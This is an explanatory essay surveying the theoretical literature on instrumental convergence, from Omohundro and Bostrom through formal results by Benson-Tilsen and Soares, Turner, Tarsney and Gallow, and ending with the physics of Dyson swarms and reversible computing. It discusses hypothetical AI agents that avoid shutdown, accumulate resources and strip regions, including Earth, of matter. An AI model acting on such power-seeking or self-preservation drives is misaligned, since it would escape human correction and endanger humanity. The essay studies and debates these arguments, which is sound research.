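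Omohundro also expected such systems to use resources efficiently. An efficiency improvement takes resources to make only once but saves them for as long as the system runs, so it makes sense to look for improvements early. A system should divide resources among its parts by what he calls the resource balance principle, which says that one more unit of a resource should add the same amount to expected utility in any part. If another tonne of steel would do more good in the power stations than in the mines, the agent should move steel to the power stations until the difference disappears. An observer who didn't know the goal could therefore expect the parts of a large installation to be roughly in proportion to one another.

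Bostrom credited Omohundro and in 2012 developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. In his version, the shared goals must be useful in a wide range of situations as well as for a wide range of final goals. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal, such as filing a tax return, without feeling one.

Of the items on Bostrom's list, better technology and more resources would change a landscape most directly. An agent that builds things has reason to improve its engineering, so that it can make more kinds of structure faster and with less material and energy. Even if it cares only about its home planet, it also has reason to collect matter from far away, which it could use to build defences around the planet or computers that work out better plans for it. Bostrom expected a sphere of infrastructure to grow outwards from where the agent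 started.

He thought even very small goals could lead to this. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there are 32 by building equipment to count them again. Arbital has a similar case in which an agent that wants to keep a single button pressed might use up the mass and energy of another star to raise the probability that the button stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. More generally, if for every plan there is a better one that uses one more joule, no plan that leaves a usable joule behind can be the best.

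But the gains from this kind of checking shrink very quickly, and Bostrom's argument requires that the agent give up nothing it cares about to get the extra resources. A slight preference for leaving stars alone would outweigh the benefit of a trillionth recount. The case for huge construction projects is therefore much stronger for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible than for one that wants 32.

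### From "gather energy" to "string up cables"

Bostrom warned that his thesis doesn't make an agent's behaviour easy to predict. We can expect the agent to pursue the shared instrumental goals, but it may do so in ways that wouldn't occur to us. Arbital contrasts "acquire resources" with "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". The first is a fairly safe prediction, because it is hard to see how having fewer resources would help with most goals. The second is less safe because there are many alternatives to pickaxes.

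A narrow prediction can never be more likely than the broad one that contains it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 95 per cent chance of gathering energy. If it does, it has a 60 per cent chance of generating the energy centrally and sending it elsewhere, and if it does that, a 50 per cent chance of using solid cables. The chance that it does all three is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29 per cent, even though each step is at least as likely as not.

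Factories, power lines and computers fall somewhere between "acquire resources" and "use pickaxes". Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* makes many of its predictions about them conditional, and with a few obvious additions the conditions look like this:

| What the agent builds | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Something that gathers matter and energy | Its goal can make use of more |
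| Factories | It processes materials in the same way many times, and a separate installation does this better |
| General-purpose factories | Different products share manufacturing steps, or plants are too expensive to build for each product |
| Rigid pipes and other fixed equipment | The most efficient layout stays the same for a long time |
| Power lines | Generating energy in a few places and transmitting it is better than generating it where it is needed |
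| Superconducting cables | Nothing transmits the energy better |
| Computers | Better plans are worth more than the calculation costs |
| Large computing centres | Central computing is more efficient than computing on the spot |

An agent rebuilding a continent would probably build factories, because it would very likely have to repeat some jobs and could probably do them better with dedicated equipment. Power lines are less certain. A house with solar panels and a good battery can do without a connection to the grid, and a very capable agent might design all its machines that way. Computers are nearly as safe a prediction as "gather energy" if the word covers anything that calculates, but a much less safe one if it means racks of silicon chips.

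The same ambiguity affects factories. A vat of microscopic machines that assemble copies of a product functions as a factory, but a visitor might mistake it for a pond. Predictions about function are therefore safer than predictions about appearance, but they are harder to use for recognising the results, because a visitor has to infer function from appearance.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee that humans can foresee what the agents will converge on. A well-informed person in 1700 could have predicted that a bakery and a hospital would both need heat and light three centuries later. They would hardly have guessed that both would get heat and light through copper wires from the same power station, since nobody in 1700 knew about that technology.

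Arbital acknowledges that we don't know whether superconductors are the best way to carry energy at the limits of technology. But it predicts that agents will become more alike as they become more capable, just as two very strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem in the same way. If so, as agents become more capable, it would be easier to predict what one will do from what another does, but harder to predict what any of them will do from what humans know.

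### A theorem about regions an agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a broad version of the claim for a simplified universe made of separate regions. As in the tiling argument, the agent scores the final contents of each region and adds up the scores, but here each region can have its own scoring rule. The agent also has resources, which let it take more actions. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there can change the agent's score.

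Their Theorem 2 shows that every optimal plan extracts resources from a region of this kind if two conditions hold. First, the agent can extract them in a way that eventually recovers the resources it uses, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy that went into making it. Second, the extracted resources would allow a higher score from everywhere else than the best the agent could get there without taking any resources from the region.

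The proof takes only a few lines. By raiding the region, the agent can beat the best score it could get by leaving the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to people who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorem is still useful because it separates the assumptions, so someone who rejects the conclusion can look for the assumption that fails.

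### The Bit Universe with eight bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorem with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells. A cell contains 0 or 1 if it is ordered and X if it is disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

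Suppose the agent gets one point for each 1 in region A, is indifferent to region B and starts with no energy:

A: 0000  B: 0110

If it spares B, it has to get its energy from A. It can burn one of A's 0s to flip another, and then do the same with the remaining pair. That leaves A as X1X1, which scores 2. If it burns all four cells of B instead, it has just enough energy to flip all of A:

A: 1111  B: XXXX

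This scores 4, so the agent burns B. It would have done the same to any other four ordered bits, whatever their pattern.

A visitor would find perfect order in region A and only disorder in region B, although the same agent produced both. Each flip burns a cell somewhere, so in a universe that starts as all 0s, at most half the cells can end up as 1s, even if the agent values every region equally. The exact fraction would change if the model burnt more or fewer cells per flip, but some disorder is unavoidable, like the paperclip maximiser's waste heat.

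An agent may destroy a region even if it cares about what is there. Suppose each 1 in B is now worth a quarter of a point. Burning all of B still scores 4. If the agent instead keeps B's two 1s, burns B's two 0s and one of A's cells, and flips A's other three cells, it scores only 3.5, so it burns the 1s that it values. If each 1 in B is worth three-quarters of a point, the second plan scores 4.5 and the agent chooses it, though this still destroys half of B. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally, in their Theorem 3, that under the conditions of Theorem 2 an agent will extract resources even from a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's contents could matter to it.

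Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with more energy available elsewhere, agents would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They find such a net loss implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

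The Bit Universe helps show when each side would be right. If we add a region C with 100 ordered cells that the agent doesn't care about, the agent can fill A with 1s by burning four cells of C, and burning B would add nothing to its score. It doesn't need to burn B, though it might anyway, since it would lose nothing by doing so. But if A contained a thousand 0s, the agent would burn every cell of B and C and still want more. Tipler's argument therefore works only for agents that can fully achieve their goals before they use up the resources, and even those agents would have no positive reason to leave humanity alone.

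### What the model leaves out

The theorem supports the claim that agents will gather energy, but not that they will build power lines. In the Bit Universe, an agent can use energy from region B in region A without using any resources to move it, so it doesn't need cables. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that their general framework could represent a technology as a resource that makes new actions possible. The framework could therefore include cables, but the theorems wouldn't determine whether an agent chose them or something else.

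The model also assumes that the regions are separable, meaning that the agent's actions in one region affect the others only through its stock of resources. A real factory leaks heat and smoke into its surroundings. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks that results based on such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

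The agent itself is unrealistic too, because it always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that a real system would have to rely on approximations and might never discover how to strip a region of its resources. They are still confident that a sufficiently powerful system would very likely do so if it could work out how.

Finally, the agent is outside the world it acts on. It has no body to power or repair, and its thinking uses no energy. It also already knows the best plan, so it has no reason to build a computer to find one, even though computers are among the most common items in forecasts of what an uncontrolled AI would build. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that the incentive to acquire computing power may apply only to agents with limited reasoning, which would include any agent that could really exist.

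## What can be predicted without knowing the goal

In the Bit Universe, we could work out which cells an agent would burn because we knew which regions it cared about. Mathematicians have also proved theorems for cases where the goal is unknown. They assume the goal is random and work out how likely the agent is to make each choice.

Imagine a robot in front of two doors. The left door opens into room A. The right door opens into a corridor that leads to rooms B and C. Once the robot enters a room, it stays there for good. We have no idea which room it wants, so we treat all six rankings of the rooms, from best to worst, as equally likely:

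ABC  ACB  BAC  BCA  CAB  CBA

The robot goes left only if A comes first, which is true of two of the six rankings. We can therefore predict that it will go right with a probability of 2/3, even though we know nothing about its preferences and it doesn't value corridors in themselves.

If the corridor leads to 99 rooms, the probability rises to 99 per cent. But we still don't know which of the 99 rooms the robot will pick. Seeing it go right reduces our uncertainty about its final room only from 6.64 bits to 6.63, so we can predict which way it will go very reliably and still know almost nothing about the end state.

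The same calculation works for the random utility functions that lead to random-looking end states. An agent with such a utility function would still tend to choose the door with more rooms behind it on its way to the end state.

### Swapping the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this kind for a much larger class of situations. It uses Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding them. The model has a finite number of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues kept the map of states and actions fixed and examined how the best behaviour changes as the rewards vary.

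An agent's power in a state here means, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot with only one room available can expect 0.5, while one that can pick the better of two can expect about 0.67.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If a set of rewards sends the robot left, exchanging the rewards of rooms A and B makes B the best room, so the robot goes right. Different sets of rewards remain different after the swap, so at least as many of them send the robot right as left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the ways of shuffling the rewards, which the door with more options cannot lose. The argument works for any initial rewards, but only if the part of the map behind the right door contains a copy of the part behind the left door.

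Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future usually has many other places where it could settle, so most shuffles of the rewards make it avoid shutdown. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid an adjacent ghost, even though most are unrelated to the game's normal score.

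Unlike real agents, these agents always find the best policy and know exactly what state they are in. The theorem about long-run behaviour predicts where an agent will tend to settle but not how it will get there. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power would be a detour under most reward functions. They also expect agents to accumulate resources, but offer this as a conjecture.

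### Decision-makers that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the swapping argument needs only a retargetable decision procedure, not an agent that finds the best policy. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever one setting leads to the smaller group of outcomes, reshuffling that setting gives at least one other that leads to the larger group. One example is a procedure controlled by a number from 1 to 6. At 1 it sends Pac-Man into the ghost, and at every other number it sends him away. It doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings keep him alive. A procedure that chooses the ghost at every setting isn't retargetable, so the paper's theorem doesn't cover it.

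The prediction that agents stay alive depends on the agents choosing actions by their outcomes. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions. Suppose that all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. An agent that gives each action a random score and takes the highest will climb down only a fifth of the time, so it will usually die. An agent that instead gives random scores to the situations it could be in much later, and aims for the highest, will usually climb down, because almost all of those situations require it to be alive.

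The agent also has to be capable enough to reach the other outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards could direct it to anything outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli think it is far more retargetable. They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable in general. If so, the tendency to keep options open should strengthen as AI systems improve.

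### How strong is the convergence?

Tarsney set out to prove a more general result, with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, which means that shuffling a utility function's values among the outcomes doesn't make that function more or less likely. It must be regular, which means that it gives every range of possible utility functions some probability. And it must be non-uniform, which means that it gives no probability to agents that value all outcomes equally, since such agents would have no goal.

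In a world with chance events, an agent chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. A dead agent has only one lottery left. Its planet might still turn out in many different ways, but the agent can no longer change their probabilities.

In his terms, a way of ranking options is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. The result depends on what it means for option A to give an agent more power than option B:

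| Notion of power | What A must offer | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers, and every slight variation on it | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

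Inclusion isn't absolutely convergent because the extra lotteries may be useless to a particular agent. A library card gives you more choice of what to read, but you have no reason to prefer having one if you only want to read a book you already own.

Interiority guarantees that the extra choice is useful. Suppose B gives outcomes X, Y and Z a one-third chance each, and A lets the agent adjust those chances by up to a percentage point. Any agent that prefers some of these outcomes to others will choose A, because it can then move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would still choose A if doing so carried a small enough risk of a bad outcome.

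The permuted versions cover cases like the two doors, where each side offers different options. If we relabel room A as room B, the right door offers everything the left door does, plus room C. But permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent, because an additional option may not change the decision. In Tarsney's example, outcome Z always has probability 1/6. An agent that goes up gets X with probability 1/2 and Y with probability 1/3. An agent that goes down can either swap those two probabilities or get X with probability 1/6 and Y with probability 2/3. Agents that prefer X go up and agents that prefer Y go down, so each direction has a 50 per cent chance. The last lottery is best for agents that prefer Y, but they would have gone down without it.

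These results give some support to items on Bostrom's list of shared instrumental goals. A living agent could usually do nothing and get the same odds of each outcome as if it had died, so staying alive keeps that option and adds others. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, since the agent can always ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, because more energy gives an agent more power in the sense of interiority only if it helps with every possible goal. Tarsney calls this connection "a bit more tenuous".

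### No complete scale of power

Tarsney proves that no scale can give every option a power score such that we could always bet on the agent choosing the option with the higher score. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has to choose between two machines. The eraser lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The booster lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

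An agent that dreads one outcome and likes all the others equally will choose the eraser, because the booster would leave a 1/12 chance of the dreaded outcome. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest will choose the booster, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which almost all agents are of the first kind, and others in which almost all are of the second. A scale that ranked either machine higher, or ranked them equally, would therefore give wrong predictions for some of these distributions.

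The same problem would arise with real structures. An unknown agent might build a sea wall to prevent a particular disaster, or a rocket to make a particular ambition possible. We can't say which is more likely unless we know whether agents of its kind have more to fear or more to hope for.

Tarsney expects better predictions about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For any agent, absolute power is at least as good as any alternative, because it includes whatever the alternatives offer. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents would pursue it unless doing so had serious downsides or their prospects were already very good. In a world with many rivals, where even the most powerful agents have to give up some options to get others, he thinks convergence may help us predict relatively little.

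An agent that could rebuild a planet has close to absolute power over it. Tarsney's result helps us predict that the agent would try to gain this power, but not what it would do with it. Once the agent can bring about any outcome, it has no more options to gain, so its choice depends entirely on its goal, as it does for the robot in the corridor choosing among 99 rooms.

### Random desires and weak biases

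The philosopher Gallow draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar mathematics in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. She assigns each way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others, and on average she values no outcome more than another.

If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An act's value is the average of the random values of its possible results, so an act with many possible results is less likely to have an extreme value than an act with a certain result, and the best of several acts tends to have an extreme value. But the bias can be slight. In one of Gallow's illustrations, her chances of choosing the three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.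 He also proves that she has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each of three acts, provided that no two of them can lead to exactly the same world.

When one choice leads to another, Sia tends to keep her options open. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize or wait for a different one, and the game ends when she takes a prize. She stops on the first day only if the first prize is better than all the later ones, so with 100 prizes she will wait on the first day 99 per cent of the time. This is the two-door example again, and Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues about it. He also finds that in many simple cases Sia is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

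Gallow denies that keeping options open is the same as staying alive. In another game, Sia can choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she will probably play, because most of her available plans begin with playing and her random desires are no more likely to count against death than for it. But the example depends on the safe option leaving her with nothing more to decide, and most ways of staying alive don't do that. Where survival keeps the other choices available, Tarsney's argument for it still holds.

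Gallow also points out that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you would still be foolish to bet on 500,000,000. And something useful isn't always worth the time or effort it takes to get. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she shouldn't develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

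Tarsney discusses Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make it trivially useful. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles you can have on the same terms. Tarsney replies that his own results matter because agents will sometimes make sacrifices and take risks to become more powerful. He adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

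The independence assumption is a bigger obstacle to applying Gallow's results to real agents. Under this assumption, knowing how much Sia values a world with a million paperclips does not help us predict how much she values the same world with one more. Her goals therefore have no pattern, and no physical agent could store such goals for a whole planet. A paperclip maximiser is better off with more steel in a huge range of situations, whereas Sia has no general reason to want it. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural he could think of and asked his critics which one they would use instead. The challenge is fair, because there is no agreed distribution over realistic goals. He also admitted that he had no idea which of the biases would prevail in the decision under discussion.

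### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that people move too quickly from "power would help this agent" to "this agent will pursue power", and from there to what he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks that neither the usual informal argument nor the theorems establish it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the starting point. It argues that we first need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two existing accounts supports the dangerous form of convergence.

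According to the informal argument, developers will release misaligned AI agents (agents with goals that people wouldn't want them to have), and these agents will seek control. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but it could be trivial, as with an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He also notes that many known failures involve very simple systems. In one case, designers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. By contrast, when Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This response is good evidence that the model understood what people want from a cancer researcher, but much weaker evidence of how a model would behave as an agent with real power.

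His best example against the theorems is Dreamland, a large network of states that replaces the shutdown state. The agent can never leave it, and does harmless things there like counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' method, most reward functions would send the agent into Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, we have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sophisticated agent might regard all these states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

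A paperclip maximiser would surely regard all outcomes in Dreamland as the same, because none of them contains paperclips. Shutdown is also a single outcome to this agent, but the outside world offers many outcomes that differ in their number of paperclips. The counting argument therefore still works for agents that care about the outside world, as long as we count only differences that matter to them. Thorstad is right that this requires us to know something about their goals.

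He also doubts that we can learn much about real values by shuffling them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped the numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that would make him a criminal, but it hardly makes him more likely to become one. Likewise, if developers train an AI reasonably well, bad shuffles of its values may be very unlikely, however many of them there are.

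Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) built on the retargetability results to bring training into the model, and they think power-seeking can still be likely after training. We can use the theorems to predict what an agent will do if we know nothing about its goal, so how well they apply to an AI depends on how much control its developers had over its goals.

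Even an agent that seeks power doesn't necessarily take it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. By his definition of power, each friend has absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks that when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of another's.

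### From open options to power stations

We can't predict from these theorems alone that an agent will build a particular structure, such as a power station. We also have to show that building it would leave the agent with better options than not building it.

Inclusion can rarely show this, because construction uses things up. An agent that dams a valley to generate electricity, for example, no longer has a dry valley. Suppose it can reach 40 end states with the energy it has now, and 90 if it first builds the dam. The 90 include 35 of the original 40, and the other 5 require a dry valley, so there are 95 end states in all. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, there is a 58 per cent chance that it needs the dam, a 5 per cent chance that it must not build it and a 37 per cent chance that it can reach its favourite with or without the dam.

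The counting argument provides only the last step of this calculation. The numbers of end states depend on how much energy the dam would produce, what it would take to build and what it would destroy, which are questions of physics and engineering. If solar panels in orbit could provide the same energy without flooding the valley, all 95 end states would remain possible, and the agent wouldn't need the dam for any of them.

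## How physical limits shape what gets built

If physics leaves only a few good designs, agents with different goals will often arrive at the same ones. What an agent wants electricity for doesn't affect whether solar panels in orbit can replace a dam. Similarly, a round pipe has the shortest wall for a given cross-section, whatever the agent uses it for. A square one needs about 13 per cent more metal, and the pressure inside pushes its flat sides outwards. Where many designs work about equally well, physics gives us no reason to expect one rather than another.

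Omohundro developed this argument in several talks and papers in 2007. One of them, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), described a rational agent as a device for converting resources into expected utility. Such an agent has a reason to get as much as possible out of each unit of matter and energy, whatever it wants.

### Equal gains from the last unit

Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an agent moves steel between its mines and its power stations until another tonne would be equally useful in either. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, used a short piece of calculus to derive the principle for two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. A program usually runs faster with more memory because it can store answers instead of recomputing them, but each extra megabyte tends to save less time than the one before.

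Let S be the total memory, and give s to the first program and S − s to the second. If t₁ and t₂ are their running times, the agent wants to make this sum as small as possible:

t₁(s) + t₂(S − s)

At the minimum, a tiny change in s makes no difference to the sum, so its derivative is zero:

t₁′(s) = t₂′(S − s)

At the best split, a little more memory would save both programs the same amount of time. Suppose there are 30 megabytes, and the programs take 400 ÷ s₁ and 100 ÷ s₂ seconds when they have s₁ and s₂ megabytes. With 15 megabytes each, they take 33.3 seconds in total. Extra memory would then save the first program 1.8 seconds per megabyte and the second only 0.4, so the agent should move some memory from the second to the first. The best split is 20 and 10, which takes 30 seconds in total, and extra memory would then save each program time at a rate of one second per megabyte.

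Omohundro compares the division of resources among a system's parts to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal. He applies the same reasoning to the sizes of the heart and lungs, the divisions of a company and the parts of a computer, including its power supply and cooling.

The mathematics is sound if returns diminish smoothly, but they don't always. Half a bridge is useless, so an agent with enough steel for one bridge shouldn't divide it between two. The principle also doesn't determine what the parts look like, and the right proportions vary with the goal. An agent that wants proofs will have more computers per mine than one that wants paperclips. A visitor would need to know a good deal about the machinery to check whether either installation was well balanced.

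### The features on Omohundro's list

To say more about appearance, we need to know which designs are efficient. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) expected pressure for efficiency to lead to atomically precise structures, computers that waste almost no energy, slow and careful physical movements, and virtual things in place of physical ones. In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) added that a single agent would tend to organise itself into a compact structure, though an agent with rivals might have reason to make its structure and energy stores hard to read.

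An agent designing a bridge can test a thousand versions in simulation and build only the best. How much else it would do virtually depends on its goal. A chess player can play all its games inside a computer, but a paperclip maximiser has to make physical paperclips.

Building with atomic precision is more speculative. When two atoms form a bond, they release energy, which normally escapes as heat. Omohundro argued that a machine with exact information about each atom's position could bring the atoms together slowly and store the energy, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. He concluded that an agent could, in principle, build something or take it apart while wasting arbitrarily little heat.

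Omohundro illustrated the possibilities with designs by the engineer Eric Drexler. One was a tabletop factory that weighs about a kilogram, runs on acetone and air, uses 1.3 kilowatts and makes about a kilogram of products an hour. Omohundro said it could make anything from laptops to diamond rings, including another factory. Drexler, who was at the talk, interrupted to say that Omohundro was "crediting the device with too much ability". He said it could make only a limited class of things, and "certainly not reversibly", although that class would still include a very broad range of working systems.

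The claim about waste-free construction went further than the machine's designer would defend. Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, still argues that factories of this general kind rest on familiar physics. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into the technology and found little consensus about whether it is feasible, how anyone would develop it or when. We can be confident that an efficient agent would want to waste less energy, but we can only guess that it would use atomically precise machines to do so.

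### The price of erasing a bit

Computers have a minimum energy cost that doesn't depend on how anyone builds them. To erase a bit, a computer sets it to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. Like forcing Yudkowsky's switch to "on", this moves at least one bit of entropy somewhere else. Frank, in *Physical Limits of Computing*, explains that putting it there takes energy, and that it takes less if the place is colder. The minimum is called Landauer's limit:

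E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The limit is 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules for each kelvin, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, a warm room. If an agent could use the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts at 300 K, it could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives about the same figure after allowing for some losses.

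Even Drexler's hypothetical mechanical processor would operate well above the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. It would do a billion calculations a second on 60 nanowatts, so each calculation would use about 21,000 times that minimum at 300 K.

However, Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can avoid most erasures through reversible computing. It can keep its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state. In principle, it has to dissipate energy only for the copied answer.

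A real reversible computer would still waste some energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that in the most realistic models, driving a calculation forwards causes a kind of friction, which falls in proportion as each step takes longer. But a slower step leaves more time for random errors, and correcting errors means erasing bits. If a step takes time τ, its total cost has this form:

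cost per step = a/τ + bτ

The constants a and b depend on the hardware. The combined loss from friction and errors is lowest when τ is √(a/b), where the two contribute equally.

When friction causes most of the energy loss, twice as many processors at half the speed do the same work with half the energy. An agent with plenty of matter and little energy would therefore build a vast number of slow processors, while one with plenty of energy and little matter would build fewer and run them faster. The thermodynamics is well established, but nobody knows how far engineers could reduce these losses.

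### A radiator wider than the Earth's orbit

All the energy an agent uses ends up as waste heat unless the agent stores it or sends it away, for example as a radio beam. The need to remove this heat affects a machine's shape more than almost anything else. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro calculated that ten billion of Drexler's processors would use about a kilowatt and fit into a cubic millimetre. He then enlarged the machine to the size of a sugar cube to let the heat escape.

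On Earth, air or water could carry heat away from the sugar cube. In space, the heat would have to leave as radiation, and a surface at 300 K radiates at most about 460 watts per square metre. The cube would need 2.2 square metres of radiator, so a compact computer can be part of a sprawling machine, and a visitor would mostly see the radiator. If you double the width of a solid block of processors, it produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface.

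The same calculation works for a star. A sphere of radius r and temperature T radiates this much power from its outer surface:

P = 4πr²σT⁴

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. If P is the Sun's output and T is 300 K, r is about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At a tenth of the temperature, each square metre radiates a ten-thousandth as much, so the sphere needs 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius. The last column of this table shows how thinly the Earth's mass would cover each sphere.

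| Temperature | Bits erased per second | Radius (Earth–Sun distances) | Mass per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 K | 3.3 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.11 | 1.8 tonnes |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.7 | 7 kilograms |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 170 | 0.7 grams |

These figures assume that all the sunlight can do work, which overstates the hottest row by about a quarter. At 300 K, the dismantled Earth would make a shell about as heavy per square metre as steel sheet one millimetre thick. At 30 K, the shell would be less than a hundredth of the weight of office paper per square metre.

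Writers call such a structure a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A solid shell would be extremely unstable, according to Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an article about work by the astronomer Brian Lacki. A Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate collectors in their own orbits, could avoid this problem. But to catch light going in every direction, the collectors would need orbits at many different angles, and they could collide at high speed if they drifted off course.

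A swarm of collectors orbiting a star needs constant upkeep. If nobody steers the collectors, their orbits become disordered and they start to collide. From then on, the time before a typical collector is hit is roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a swarm that blocks one per cent of the light and has one-year orbits, that is about a century. Each crash produces fragments that cause more crashes, until the swarm is dust. In our solar system, Jupiter's gravity alone would destroy an untended swarm within several hundred thousand years. An agent that wanted a lasting swarm might therefore remove the planets, even if it had no other use for them.

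### Cold and enormous, or small and hot?

An agent might do better with several swarms, one inside another. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) describes how a second swarm could run on the waste heat of the first, a third on the waste heat of the second, and so on until the outermost was nearly as cold as the background radiation that fills space. This arrangement is called a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

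But Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found little or no advantage in nesting shells for computation. The figures above show why. An inner swarm at 300 K erases 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second and passes its heat outward. An ideal engine working between 300 K and 30 K can turn 90 per cent of that heat into work, which lets the outer swarm erase another 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ bits a second. The total is 1.3 × 10⁴⁸, the same as for a single swarm at 30 K. Each erasure produces a fixed amount of entropy, and all of it has to leave through the outermost surface, so the temperature there sets the total.

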